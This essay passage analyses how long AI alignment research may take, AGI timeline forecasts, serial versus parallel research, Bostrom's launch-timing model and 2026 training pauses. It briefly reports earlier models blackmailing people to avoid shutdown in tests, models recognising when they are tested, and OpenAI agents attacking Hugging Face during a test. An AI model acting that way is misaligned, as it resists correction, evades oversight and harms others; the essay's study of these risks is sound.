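Yudkowsky and Soares have since given much longer estimates. In *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that humanity could probably solve alignment for superintelligence in a hundred years with unlimited retries. Without retries, they think humanity would very likely get it wrong even with three hundred years. They define a solution as a theory of intelligence, of how AIs change as they get smarter, and of how to point them in a direction that stays stable. They argue that scientists usually discover a favourite theory is wrong when an experiment fails, and that a failed experiment with superintelligence would kill everyone. If that is right, an estimate in years is of little use without an account of what researchers will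 be able to test safely.

Researchers at the AI companies have become more hopeful, but they rarely give a date. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike writes that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". He led the OpenAI team with Ilya Sutskever and now leads a similar one at Anthropic. His goal is to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research, and that they trust to do it more than they trust themselves. That model would then work out how to align superintelligence. He bases his optimism on how easily Anthropic corrected bad behaviour in its 2025 models. He also says that his team spent much of that year on tasks where success is hard to judge, and made little progress.

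His colleague Evan Hubinger agrees that current models are fairly well aligned, but in *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* (2025) he argues that two harder problems still need solving. One is overseeing systems that are smarter than their overseers. The other is making models behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well in situations nobody can check. He thinks researchers have hardly met the difficult versions of either problem yet, because people can still read what models do and see what is wrong with it. He thinks the evidence does not rule out a problem as large as Apollo, though he is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP. He supports handing work to an automated researcher, but thinks people must also work on the hard parts themselves. Much of his disagreement with Leike is therefore about how much humans have to finish.

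In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, measures success by whether AI is reliable and secure enough for the ways people use it. He thinks alignment is improving, but not fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes. He expects progress to take many rounds of experiments and doubts that one clever idea is all that is missing.

Other researchers think the work is mostly done. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment research. David Dalrymple, who directs a research programme for the British government, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if there is no more progress on alignment.

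These people have seen much the same evidence, so the spread of their opinions shows how little that evidence settles. Where they work may also affect which opinions the public hears. Roger points out that people who think alignment is nearly impossible may choose not to work at an AI company.

Some numbers in this literature could be mistaken for estimates of the time needed. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes plans with ten years, one to three years, and two to nine months of lead time for safety work, but these are the amounts of time that different levels of political will might allow. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* (2025) only asks whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of serial research.

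### Extending a trend

One way to estimate this without relying on opinion is to study a research programme that has a good measure of progress. Work on adversarial robustness has one of the longest records. An attacker can make an image classifier mistake a frog for a truck by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers test resistance to these attacks by counting how many altered images a model still classifies correctly, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories.

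In June 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT reached about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images altered to fool the model. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt 2022) reports a best score of 66.6% five years later, and takes 90% as roughly what an expert would score. If accuracy keeps rising by 4.3 points a year, models will reach 90% in late 2027. But the gap to 90% also roughly halved over those five years, from 45 points to 23. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, models won't get within one point of 90% until 2046. These two reasonable ways of extending the same record give dates almost 20 years apart.

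Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached the next milestone, 73.7%, in 2024. The straight line would have given 74.5% and the halving curve 71.6%, so the straight line was closer. But the same researchers also studied how robustness improves with larger models and more data, and predicted that it would level off near 90%. They estimated that human performance levels off there too, because some attacks change a picture so much that it no longer clearly shows the original object. The last few points may therefore take much longer to gain than the record so far suggests.

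Professional forecasters did not do much better with this problem. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group ran a contest in which forecasters predicted AI progress. Their forecast for robustness in June 2022 was 70.4%, which was about four points too high. On MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving, they expected 12.7% and the best model got 50.3%. Steinhardt noted that robustness was the only one of the contest's four tests on which progress was slower than expected. One year and one safety measure are too little to establish a pattern, but someone who similarly overestimated progress on alignment and underestimated progress in capabilities would expect to have more time than they had.

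A high score on CIFAR-10 would also leave much of the real problem unsolved, since real attackers can do more than slightly alter small pictures. The same difficulty affects measures of alignment itself. Anthropic has one AI try to get another to misbehave and a third judge the result. Leike reports that models improved clearly on this test between May and November 2025. In scenarios where earlier models had blackmailed people to avoid being shut down, misbehaviour fell to nearly zero with the model released on 29 September. Leike doesn't conclude that alignment is solved, although a trend line through those results would suggest that the blackmail problem was solved that day. His reason is that the test works only as long as people can understand what the models are doing. Some models can also tell when they are being tested, although he thinks this explains only a small part of the improvement.

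*How hard a problem is alignment* extrapolates from the progress of the whole field. Roger's gut feeling is that alignment is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% if you leave out routine work that AI might soon take over. With the field growing by 20% a year, in five years researchers will have done about two and a half times as much work as they have so far, which would bring alignment to 25% or 50%. Continuing his calculation gives about 13 years to finish from the lower starting point and nine from the higher, or between five and eight years if the field grew by 50% a year instead.

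The calculation assumes that the last tenth of the problem takes no more work than the first, an assumption Roger himself doubts. It also leaves out duplicated effort and the time needed for steps that must happen in sequence.

### How far apart the answers are

The methods give these dates for roughly the same problem, aligning AI that is more capable than the people overseeing it:

| Method | When the problem is solved |
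|---|---|
| Similar problems: conjectures | even chance by 2126 |
| Similar problems: steam-engine safety | 2028–2032 |
| Similar problems: Apollo | 2058 |
| Stages: OpenAI's plan, as announced | 2027 |
| Stages: the same plan, with typical overruns | 2030–2039 |
| Opinion: 10 to 30 years of serial research | 2035–2055 |
| Opinion: Yudkowsky and Soares, without retries | probably not by 2326 |
| Trend: 10% or 20% done, growing by 20% a year | 2035–2039 |

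Averaging these dates would make little sense, because most of the disagreement is about what kind of problem alignment is. The steam-engine, Apollo and trend figures rest on the assumption that more people can finish the work faster. The conjectures and the range for serial research apply to problems that may take decades however many people work on them.

A combined estimate depends mostly on how much weight each method gets. Suppose the deadline is the end of 2039. The conjectures give about a 9% chance of a solution by then, and the trend, taken literally, gives 100%. Weighting them equally gives 54%, and putting 80% of the weight on the conjectures gives 27%. Refining the conjectures' half-life from 100 years to 117 would change either result by about one percentage point.

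It may therefore be more useful to find out which kind of problem alignment is. *Understanding how hard alignment is* argues that this could be much easier than solving alignment. Researchers who expect alignment to be hard could state their reasons precisely enough to predict how today's weaker systems should fail, and then test the predictions. A commenter on the post replied that many of the hard problems seem unrelated to the easy ones, so researchers could solve easy problems for years without learning whether the hard ones are real. This objection applies best to tests that only check whether models behave well. But researchers can test a theory that a certain kind of training should make a small model deceptive by training one that way and checking whether it deceives.

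## When must a solution be ready, and can that date be moved?

Researchers need to know when a solution must be ready as well as how long it will take. The usual deadline, "before AGI", is too vague to plan with. In February 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that the best existing systems already count as AGI. By that definition the deadline would have already passed, although the most dangerous systems are still to come. Discussing the article in *Broad Timelines*, Ord sets the bar for AGI higher but agrees that the matter is debatable. He compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can see the cloud clearly from below, but once they are in the mist they can't say exactly when they entered it.

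Most safety work has to be ready before a more specific event. One such event is when AI starts doing most AI research. People will then depend on AI to build its successors, so they will need a way to tell whether it is doing the work honestly. Another is when AI becomes capable of taking control from people if it is misaligned. Methods for preventing that have to work by then. A theory of how to keep superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) pointed in a stable direction could come later, as long as people have kept control of earlier systems.

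Suppose these events happen at the start of 2029, 2031 and 2034. Work on a problem with a serial span of six years, started in late 2026, would finish in late 2032. That is more than a year early if the solution is needed for superintelligence, but almost two years late if it is needed to prevent a takeover.

The gaps between the events are uncertain too. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by 2027, by 2045 or in between. It suggests that progress after automation will probably be slower if automation comes some years after 2027. If so, late automation would also give researchers more time to work with automated systems before superintelligence arrives.

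Ord's own threshold, transformative AI, also covers a range of dates. His examples include a possible takeover, a doubled rate of technological progress, and AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, which might come years after the doubling. He chose this threshold because most plans need to produce results before such changes, which would disrupt plans that produce results later.

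### When forecasters expect AI to arrive

Ord collects several forecasts, along with the definition each forecaster used. Two more come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, and from the medians listed that July on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts.

| Forecaster | What AI can do by then | Median |
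|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the *AI 2027* scenario | match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster | learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does | 2032 |
| Metaculus | count as the "first general AI system" | 2032 |
| Ord | take over if misaligned, and double the rate of scientific progress | 2038 |
| Ege Erdil | do all remote work | 2045 |
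| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | beat 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

The 2050 median applies only if most of the expert panel agree that AGI existed before 2100, and the experts gave that an 80% chance. Their chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%, and their median without that condition is later than 2050. In another 2026 report, the institute also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

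The forecasts differ partly because they define advanced AI differently. Metaculus's median for a separate question about "weakly general AI" was August 2028, four years before the median in the table. Fewer forecasts cover the automation of AI research. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI building its successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028.

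Ord's main point is that none of these medians is very informative by itself. The most likely year in Kokotajlo's distribution is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that AI reaches his threshold by then. His 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance on either side, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own interval, from March 2026, runs from three to 100 years, or 2029 to 2126.

Ord also divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential terms, with 28% in the current one, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. If Kokotajlo's threshold is the deadline, this gives the chance that research started in autumn 2026 will finish in time:

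| Serial span | Finishes | Chance of being in time | If the deadline were simply 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2 years | January 2029 | 72% | in time |
| about 6 years | January 2033 | 37% | too late |
| about 10 years | January 2037 | 24% | too late |
| about 25 years | 2051 | 10% | too late |

The two-year project has more than a one in four chance of being too late, and the six-year project has more than a one in three chance of being in time. Someone who planned for 2030 alone would overlook both chances, treating the two-year project as safe and giving up on the others.

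A forecast given as a single year is also easy to misunderstand. Most people who hear "four years" take it to mean three to five. Ord thinks much of the apparent disagreement about timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. For example, one person says AI could transform the world within a few years and another says it will more likely take 10 or 20, but both statements are true on Ord's own distribution. He also expects some people to call the *AI 2027* scenario a failed prediction when 2027 passes, because so many news outlets reported it as a forecast when it was meant as an illustration.

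Ord argues for a broad distribution partly because well-informed people disagree so much. Someone with a narrow range must think it very unlikely that any of the others see things more clearly, but in a disagreement between equals, the other person should see more clearly about half the time. The forecasters are also less certain than their medians suggest. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster, each gave a distribution for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a good deal. That year Epoch AI gathered the leading estimates for transformative AI, and every one had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide.

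Forecasters have also changed their minds quickly. The average forecast on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five within five years, and AI researchers in a large survey gave timelines about 30% shorter in 2023 than in 2022. This supports Ord, because a forecaster who had committed to a narrow range before that period would probably have been wrong. It also makes the intervals from 2023 out of date, so relying on them would put too much weight on late arrival. The institute's warning about its own experts suggests the same. The changed forecasts and the warning are reasons for an earlier median, but neither justifies a narrow range, and Ord wants society's work as a whole to cover both early and late arrival.

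### Does alignment research that speeds up AI do more harm than good?

All these forecasts assume some rate of progress, which researchers can change. Soares's post introducing his toy model responds to people who defend capabilities research on the ground that it helps alignment even more. In his telling, they claim two units of alignment progress for each unit of capabilities progress. He thinks alignment is short of serial time, not parallelizable work, and that these researchers are usually using up serial time to get parallelizable work done.

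Soares imagines a conscientious researcher who makes the best case for going faster. Alignment is hard partly because nobody has an artificial mind to study, so this researcher wants to build one sooner and is willing to stop before going further becomes too dangerous. By then, the researcher says, the best scientists will want to work on alignment and there will be plenty of money for it.

Soares replies that little time will be left once advanced AI is close. Several groups tend to make the same discovery at about the same time, researchers publish their key ideas, companies are bad at keeping secrets from hackers, and excited people will persuade themselves that it is fine to go on. He expects a few years at best, which is too short for the field to rebuild its concepts several times, as he thinks it may need to.

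In the toy model, bringing AGI forward by two years is fatal because there is only one year of slack. When the deadline is uncertain, the harm depends on when the research would finish. If every date in Kokotajlo's distribution came a year earlier, research that would finish around 2031 would lose about nine percentage points of its chance of being in time, because he puts 35% on the four years from January 2029, or about nine points a year. The loss would be about three points for research finishing around 2035 and about one point for research finishing around 2045.

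So losing a year matters least for the very long research that Soares most wants to protect, because that research will probably be too late anyway. On these numbers, his argument is strongest for serial work that could be done within about six years. It would apply to longer work if the deadline were probably later, and Soares does expect to have more time in the futures where alignment succeeds.

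One reader asked Soares to put numbers on the harm, suspecting that a typical project's effect on timelines is small compared with its other effects. No single project is likely to bring AI forward by a year. A project that brings it forward by a week lowers the chance that the 2031 research is ready in time by less than 0.2 percentage points, and a useful result could easily outweigh that loss. But if thousands of people reason this way, their projects together could bring AI forward by years.

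Soares supports some alignment research that might speed up AI. For example, he would like more people to work on the theory of minds and goals, provided they don't publish large advances that are especially likely to bring AGI closer. He thinks such unusual research is less likely than mainstream research to shorten timelines but could shorten them by more, because when mainstream researchers hold back an idea, somebody else often has it a few months later.

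*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from the London AI safety company Conjecture, similarly argues that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AGI should regard speeding up public progress toward AGI as obviously bad. It allows that some circumstances may require doing so, but says people accept far too little evidence that those circumstances exist.

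Researchers could instead try to speed up only the capabilities that help with safety. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* discusses this idea. Its main example is philosophical reasoning, because AI systems that were better at it might help people with the conceptual parts of alignment. The post also gives the objection that the same problems hold back both alignment work and capabilities. An AI that can judge whether a vague argument about minds is sound can probably also judge whether a vague idea for a better AI is worth trying.

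### Are later years worth more than earlier ones?

Several people have replied that a year close to the arrival of dangerous AI is worth more to safety than a year now. In 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued for short timelines followed by a slow takeoff, meaning a gradual rise from the first AGI to much more capable systems. *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* quotes his reasons. An early arrival would mean a smaller compute overhang, the stock of computing power that a new method could suddenly use, and a slow takeoff would give researchers more time to learn by experiment. He added that companies would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

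Readers in that discussion doubted that OpenAI was acting on this argument. One pointed out that Altman later tried to raise money for making AI chips, which would increase the available computing power. Another thought ChatGPT had worsened the race between companies, making it harder for them to slow down together. These objections concern OpenAI more than the argument, which still depends on whether companies will slow down when it matters.

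Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI and later founded a nonprofit for alignment research, gave a more careful version of this argument in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). The essay defends his work on training models with people's ratings of their answers. He argues that avoiding such methods would have left people underestimating AI for longer, and that change would have been more abrupt when they found out. Conjecture criticised this kind of argument, and Christiano replied with an example. Suppose making AI look a year more advanced now brings the final date forward by only half a year, because other things that drive progress, such as chips and investment, also take time. The world then loses a year now and gains half a year later, and the gain equals the loss if later years are twice as valuable.

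Faster AI progress does no net harm if r × v is at least 1, where r is the fraction of a lost year that is regained later and v is the number of present years each later year is worth. Christiano thought most safety work at the time was less than a tenth as valuable as work done closer to the danger, though he thought the average difference was smaller. Even so, he judged that faster progress had probably been good for safety only until around GPT-3, in 2020, and was harmful by 2023. Conjecture put the turning point a year earlier, at GPT-2.

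Later years are more useful than earlier ones for only some kinds of research. Someone testing a powerful model gains a lot from having the real system, but a theorist who needs three more years of thought needs three years with or without it. Suppose a powerful model will arrive at the start of 2032 and AI capable of taking over will arrive at the start of 2034. A theory already under way will be finished in mid-2033, in time for the takeover date, but tests on the model will take two and a half years and finish half a year late. Now suppose developers bring the model forward by two years and, as in Christiano's example, this brings the takeover date forward by one. The tests can now run from the start of 2030 to mid-2032, before the new deadline at the start of 2033, but the theory will be half a year late.

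The disagreement between Soares and Christiano is therefore partly about which of these two kinds of work alignment needs. It is also about whether faster progress now means slower progress later, and there is little evidence on that. A preliminary AI Impacts analysis of advances in AI and other technologies suggested that a large advance does not affect the rate of progress afterwards. If so, a year lost now would not be regained later. But the analysis used limited data and no rigorous statistics, and the researcher who described it still guessed that Christiano was right.

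If later years are worth more, the timing of a delay matters. A careful company that slows down today may lose its lead, leaving it less time to be careful when its systems become dangerous. Standards and agreements that take effect once systems are dangerous add time when Christiano values it most. One reader of Soares's post thought the crucial period runs from when people understand the basic shape of AGI to when it becomes strongly superintelligent, and that each doubling of that period might be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the whole future. Another expected superintelligence to arrive before anyone understood it, which would leave no such period to extend.

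People may also not need a complete theory. The reader of Soares's post who thought a craft might be good enough suggested that developers could use each generation of aligned systems to improve the craft before building the next. Developers would then face a series of short deadlines instead of a single one, and could always meet them if they held back each new generation until they knew how to align it.

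But they could fall behind. Suppose a new generation arrives every six months and aligning the first takes five. If each generation takes 10% longer to align than the one before, the third takes just over six months, and the work falls further behind with every generation after that. The reader expected at least a few years to pass between AI at the level of an unexceptional person and AI at the level of a great mathematician, which would give the craft time to develop. If the same change took a few weeks, trial and error would be much less useful.

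### How long would it be worth waiting?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how long a delay would be best for people alive today, given that waiting could make AI safer but also has drawbacks. He compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who has to decide when to have a dangerous operation. Surgeons may get better, but the patient may die while waiting.

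In his simplest model, people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. A successful launch would cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds and raise the average to 1,400 years, while a failed launch would kill everybody at once. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of failure was below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is about 40.

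The choice of a date is more interesting. Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk of a failed launch by a constant percentage each year. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before the launch (1/40), m₁ the yearly chance after a successful one (1/1,400), and k the rate at which the risk falls. His assumptions then imply that people should launch as soon as the risk is no higher than

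P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

If the risk falls by a fraction s each year, k is −ln(1 − s). The table gives this threshold and the waits that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reports for three levels of current risk.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk is 20% | Wait if risk is 50% | Wait if risk is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
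| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

The best wait before launch is short if safety research is either very fast or very slow. Suppose the risk of dying from a launch is 50% now. If that risk falls by 99% a year, waiting one year removes nearly all of it. If it falls by 1% a year, waiting one year lowers it by only half a percentage point. During that year one person in 40 dies, and half of them would have survived a launch, so the wait loses about 1.25 points of survival and gains 0.5. Waiting most of a decade is worthwhile only if the risk falls at a moderate rate, such as 10% a year.

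The results for slow progress are also the least stable. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait in Bostrom's model is zero. It becomes 29 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before, because the centuries they stand to gain then count for much less. It returns to zero if life after the launch is also twice as good, and becomes 4.4 years if, on top of both changes, people value extra years less the more they already have. If the risk instead falls by 50% a year, the wait stays between 3.2 and 3.9 years under the same changes. The model therefore offers fairly firm guidance to someone who thinks safety research is fast, but much less to someone who agrees with Soares.

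A constant rate of progress also fits serial research badly, because a theory that takes 25 years may do little to reduce the risk until it is finished. Suppose the risk stays at 50% until then and drops to 5%. On Bostrom's simplest assumptions, launching now gives a life expectancy of 700 years and waiting 25 years gives about 730, so waiting is slightly better even after counting the people who die in the meantime. If the risk today is 80%, waiting is much better, and would still be better for a theory that took up to 67 years. But these figures assume the theory is certain to succeed. If the risk is 50% and the theory has only an even chance of working, waiting gives about 560 years, so launching now is better.

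In Bostrom's more detailed model, the speed of safety progress changes over time. Before AGI exists, researchers have only weaker systems to study, and the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year. Once they have AGI but haven't yet deployed it, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% for a year, then 5% or 10% for five years, and 2% after that. The risk falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years after AGI is built. If AGI is ten years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then, the best pause before deployment is about four months when today's risk is 20% and 1.3 years when it is 50% or more.

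These pauses mostly reflect Bostrom's assumptions. He has the two fast periods end at four months and 1.3 years, and he chose those lengths as illustrations, not measurements. If the useful period with a new system lasted three years, the best pause might well be three years too.

If people could also choose when to reach AGI, hurrying would often be best in Bostrom's model. With AGI ten years away and a risk of 50%, the best plan is to build it at once and then pause for 1.3 years, launching 8.7 years earlier than planned. Soares would consider this terrible advice, since it gives up almost nine years of serial time. The result depends on the assumptions that research is much faster with the real system, which is an extreme form of Christiano's point, and that people will be able to pause once they have AGI. Bostrom notes that pausing at that stage may be easier than slowing down beforehand,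 when the pace depends on fierce competition.

The model also counts only the interests of people alive now, a position philosophers call person-affecting. It gives no weight to later generations who would never exist if the launch failed. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best launch date is about nine years away, when there is still a 32% chance of killing everyone. Someone who cared about future generations would probably wait much longer, and Bostrom showed in earlier work that very long delays can be best when those generations count. He leaves them out of the 2026 paper and says that the paper does not support any particular policy by itself.

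Even a person who only cares about people alive now might wait longer if medicine improved. Most of the harm from waiting is deaths from ageing and disease, and a good treatment for ageing would reduce them. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI already exists, the risk is 50%, and death rates before the launch fall to the level he expects after it. This lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 years if people discount the future at half the rate.

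Bostrom lists ways that trying to pause could backfire. People who pause too early, and see no benefit, may refuse to do it again when it would help. Development may move to less careful companies or countries, or into military projects. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances very suddenly when the pause ends. In that case, the pause would allow more time for serial research before the deadline, but less time afterwards to learn from each new system.

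### The pauses of 2026

AI companies did stop some work in 2026, though for much shorter periods. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in late September, and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

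That month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "an extra year or two" in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His timeline had been among the shortest. In early 2025 he wrote that AI comparable to a country of geniuses would almost certainly arrive by 2030. The news agency ANI reported that his essay proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress between companies, and cooperation between countries. Altman agreed that companies needed to slow down in this way. But Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, who don't delay anything unless somebody acts on what they find. And Donald Trump said the US was "not going to be putting on brakes".

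A pause by one company may move the deadline very little. Suppose three companies would build AI capable of taking over in January 2032, July 2032 and January 2033. If the leader pauses for two years, the deadline moves by only six months, because the second company would still build it in July 2032. All three would have to pause to move the deadline by two years.

The delays can be compared with how long different kinds of research have taken or might take:

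| Delay or research | Length |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in August 2026 | 2 weeks |
| One step in Anthropic's interpretability research, 2022–2024 | about 1 year |
| A common best pause in Bostrom's detailed model | 1.3 years |
| The delay Amodei asked for | 1–2 years |
| OpenAI's 2023 plan for aligning superintelligence | 4 years |
| A direct test of what five years of AI advice does to people's judgement | 5 years |
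| Einstein's path to general relativity | 8 years |
| The long pieces in Soares's toy model | 25 years |

Two weeks is long enough to fix a known fault or tighten security, but not to do research in which several slow steps depend on one another. A delay of one or two years would allow one or two more rounds of experiments like those Anthropic ran on its models. It would be too short to start and finish any of the longer projects in the table.

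A delay can still help a long project that has already begun. If every date in Kokotajlo's distribution came two years later, research due to finish in early 2032 would be about 18 percentage points more likely to be ready in time. The gain would be six or seven points for research due in 2036 and about two for research due in 2045. These gains depend on when the work started. If all the leading companies stopped for two years from 2030, when they would otherwise have built AI capable of taking over, a theorist who began in 2026 would have six years before the deadline, while one who waited for the pause to begin would have two.

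## When does more work on a problem change the outcome?

Starting a project a year late lowers its chance of finishing in time by the same amount as moving every possible deadline a year closer. How much the chance falls depends on when the project would finish.

### What a year's delay costs

Suppose a problem takes S years to solve from the day work starts, and the deadline is D years from now. Nobody knows D, only how likely each value is. Work that starts now succeeds if D is more than S. Work that starts a year from now succeeds only if D is more than S + 1. So a year's delay lowers the chance of success by

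P(D > S) − P(D > S + 1) = P(S < D ≤ S + 1)

The probability that a one-year delay makes the project fail is the probability that the deadline falls in the year after the planned finish. If the deadline comes before that year, the project would have failed anyway, and if it comes after, the project succeeds despite the delay.

For example, suppose the deadline has a 5% chance of falling in each of years 1 and 2, 10% in each of years 3 to 6, 3% in each of years 7 to 16, and 0.5% in each of the 40 years after that. (The derivation and these probabilities are an original illustration, not a published result or anyone's forecast.)

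| Serial span | Chance of success if work starts now | Cost of a one-year delay | Cost of a five-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95% | 5 points | 45 points |
| 4 years | 70% | 10 points | 29 points |
| 10 years | 38% | 3 points | 15 points |
| 25 years | 15.5% | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |

A one-year delay does the most harm when it affects the four-year problem, because work on that problem would finish in the middle of the most dangerous years, and the least when it affects the 25-year problem.

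The one-year problem is half as urgent as the four-year problem today, but it becomes more urgent if no one works on it. The first year of delay lowers the chance of success by 5 percentage points, and each of the next four lowers it by 10, so after five years it has fallen from 95% to 50%. The sixth year lowers it by only 3 points because the most dangerous years are over by then.

These are today's probabilities. If two years pass and the deadline hasn't come, each remaining probability rises by a ninth, because together they must again add up to 100%. Putting off the one-year problem for another year would then lower the chance of solving it in time by about 11 percentage points, more than twice as much as a one-year delay does now.

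The time a problem takes to solve is also uncertain, and planning with the average can be misleading. If a problem is equally likely to take four years or ten, the expected loss from a year's delay is 6.5 points, halfway between 10 and 3. Someone who planned for the average of seven years would estimate the loss at 3 points, less than half the correct figure.

The table is also based on the assumption that solving one problem is useful even if the others remain unsolved. Soares assumed that alignment fails unless researchers finish every piece of it. If they need to solve both the four-year and the ten-year problem, their chance of doing so in time is 38%, the same as for the ten-year problem alone, because any deadline that leaves time for the longer problem also leaves time for the shorter one. Researchers can then delay the four-year problem by six years without lowering that chance, so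 only the ten-year problem is urgent. We therefore can't rank problems by urgency until we know whether solving one is useful without solving the others.

### What is an extra worker worth?

An extra worker raises the chance of success by the time they save, in years, multiplied by the same yearly probability of the deadline arriving. Suppose the four-year problem consists of 40 person-years of separate tests, and ten people are sharing them. An eleventh person would let them finish about four months sooner. The chance of the deadline falling in those four months is 3.6%, so the eleventh person adds 3.6 percentage points to the chance of success.

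Now suppose the four years of work consist of steps that one theorist has to complete in order. A second theorist working on the same steps would save no time. With their present staff, the two problems are equally urgent, because starting either one a year late loses 10 points. But adding people would help only with the tests.

The tests can also start later, if enough people will be available then. Forty people could do them in a year, so if they started three years from now, they would finish at the same time as ten people starting today. If the tests started three and a half years from now, it would take 80 people to finish them by the same date. The theorist can't make up for a late start by adding people.

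This table shows how much one more person adds to the tests for teams of different sizes, assuming the deadline is equally likely to fall at any point in each year.

| People | Time to finish | Chance of success | Value of one more person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 years | 44% | 4.0 points |
| 7 | 5.7 years | 53% | 7.1 points |
| 10 | 4 years | 70% | 3.6 points |
| 20 | 2 years | 90% | 0.5 points |
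| 40 | 1 year | 95% | 0.1 points |

The eighth person improves the chance of finishing before the deadline more than the sixth does, because the years they save are ones in which the deadline is especially likely to fall. After that, each new person saves less time than the one before.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a similar calculation in 2014, in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*. He had in mind problems like finding a malaria vaccine, where every year of having the solution brings some benefit. If a field is spending R dollars a year when it solves the problem, an extra dollar today brings the solution forward by 1/R years. He multiplies this by the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, and averages over the years in which the solution might arrive. When there is a deadline, this benefit is the chance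 that the deadline falls in the year gained.

In this calculation, R is the number of people working on the problem when it is solved. If that number is 100, an extra person-year of work today brings the solution forward by less than four days. In a year with a 10% chance of the deadline, that raises the chance of solving the problem in time by 0.1 percentage points. If the number is 1,000, the extra person-year brings the solution forward by about nine hours and raises the chance by 0.01 percentage points. But this assumes that later workers could do the same work just as well. If some steps must be done in order, a person who starts them a year before anyone else would have can bring the solution forward by a year.

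### When extra work adds little

Extra work on a problem may be worth little because other people will solve it anyway, nobody can solve it in time, it may never arise, or it already has as many people as can usefully work on it.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough. In a passage that Transformer quotes, he writes that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes. He doesn't expect any new model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models are expensive, improve slowly during training, and have so far been only modestly better than their predecessors.

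If David Dalrymple is right that the chance of extinction from AI is 5–8% even with no further progress on alignment, more research can lower it by at most eight percentage points. That would still be a large reduction, and extra work might achieve it quickly or slowly. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". Jan Leike replied to the optimists that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet, and that a problem being solvable doesn't mean anyone has solved it. Anyone who leaves a problem because they expect others to solve it is also relying on those others not to leave for the same reason.

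Even if others would certainly have solved a problem, extra work may let them move on to something else sooner. Cotton-Barratt includes this benefit in his calculation, though he expects it will rarely change the answer by more than a factor of two.

In the illustration, researchers will probably not solve the 25-year problem in time, and even a discovery that saved a full year would raise their chance of success by only half a percentage point. Other problems are hopeless for now because nobody knows how to begin. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 forum post, quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that time travel, teleportation and antigravity were not important problems "because we do not have an attack". A commenter added that Rob Bensinger, of Soares's institute, had similarly said of AI risk that the institute's researchers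 saw no promising way to attack the core problem.

If a problem may never arise, we have to multiply the value of solving it by the chance that it does. Suppose the four-year problem is how to make one particular design of AI honest, and there is a one in five chance that developers will use that design. The expected loss from a year's delay is then 2 points instead of 10.

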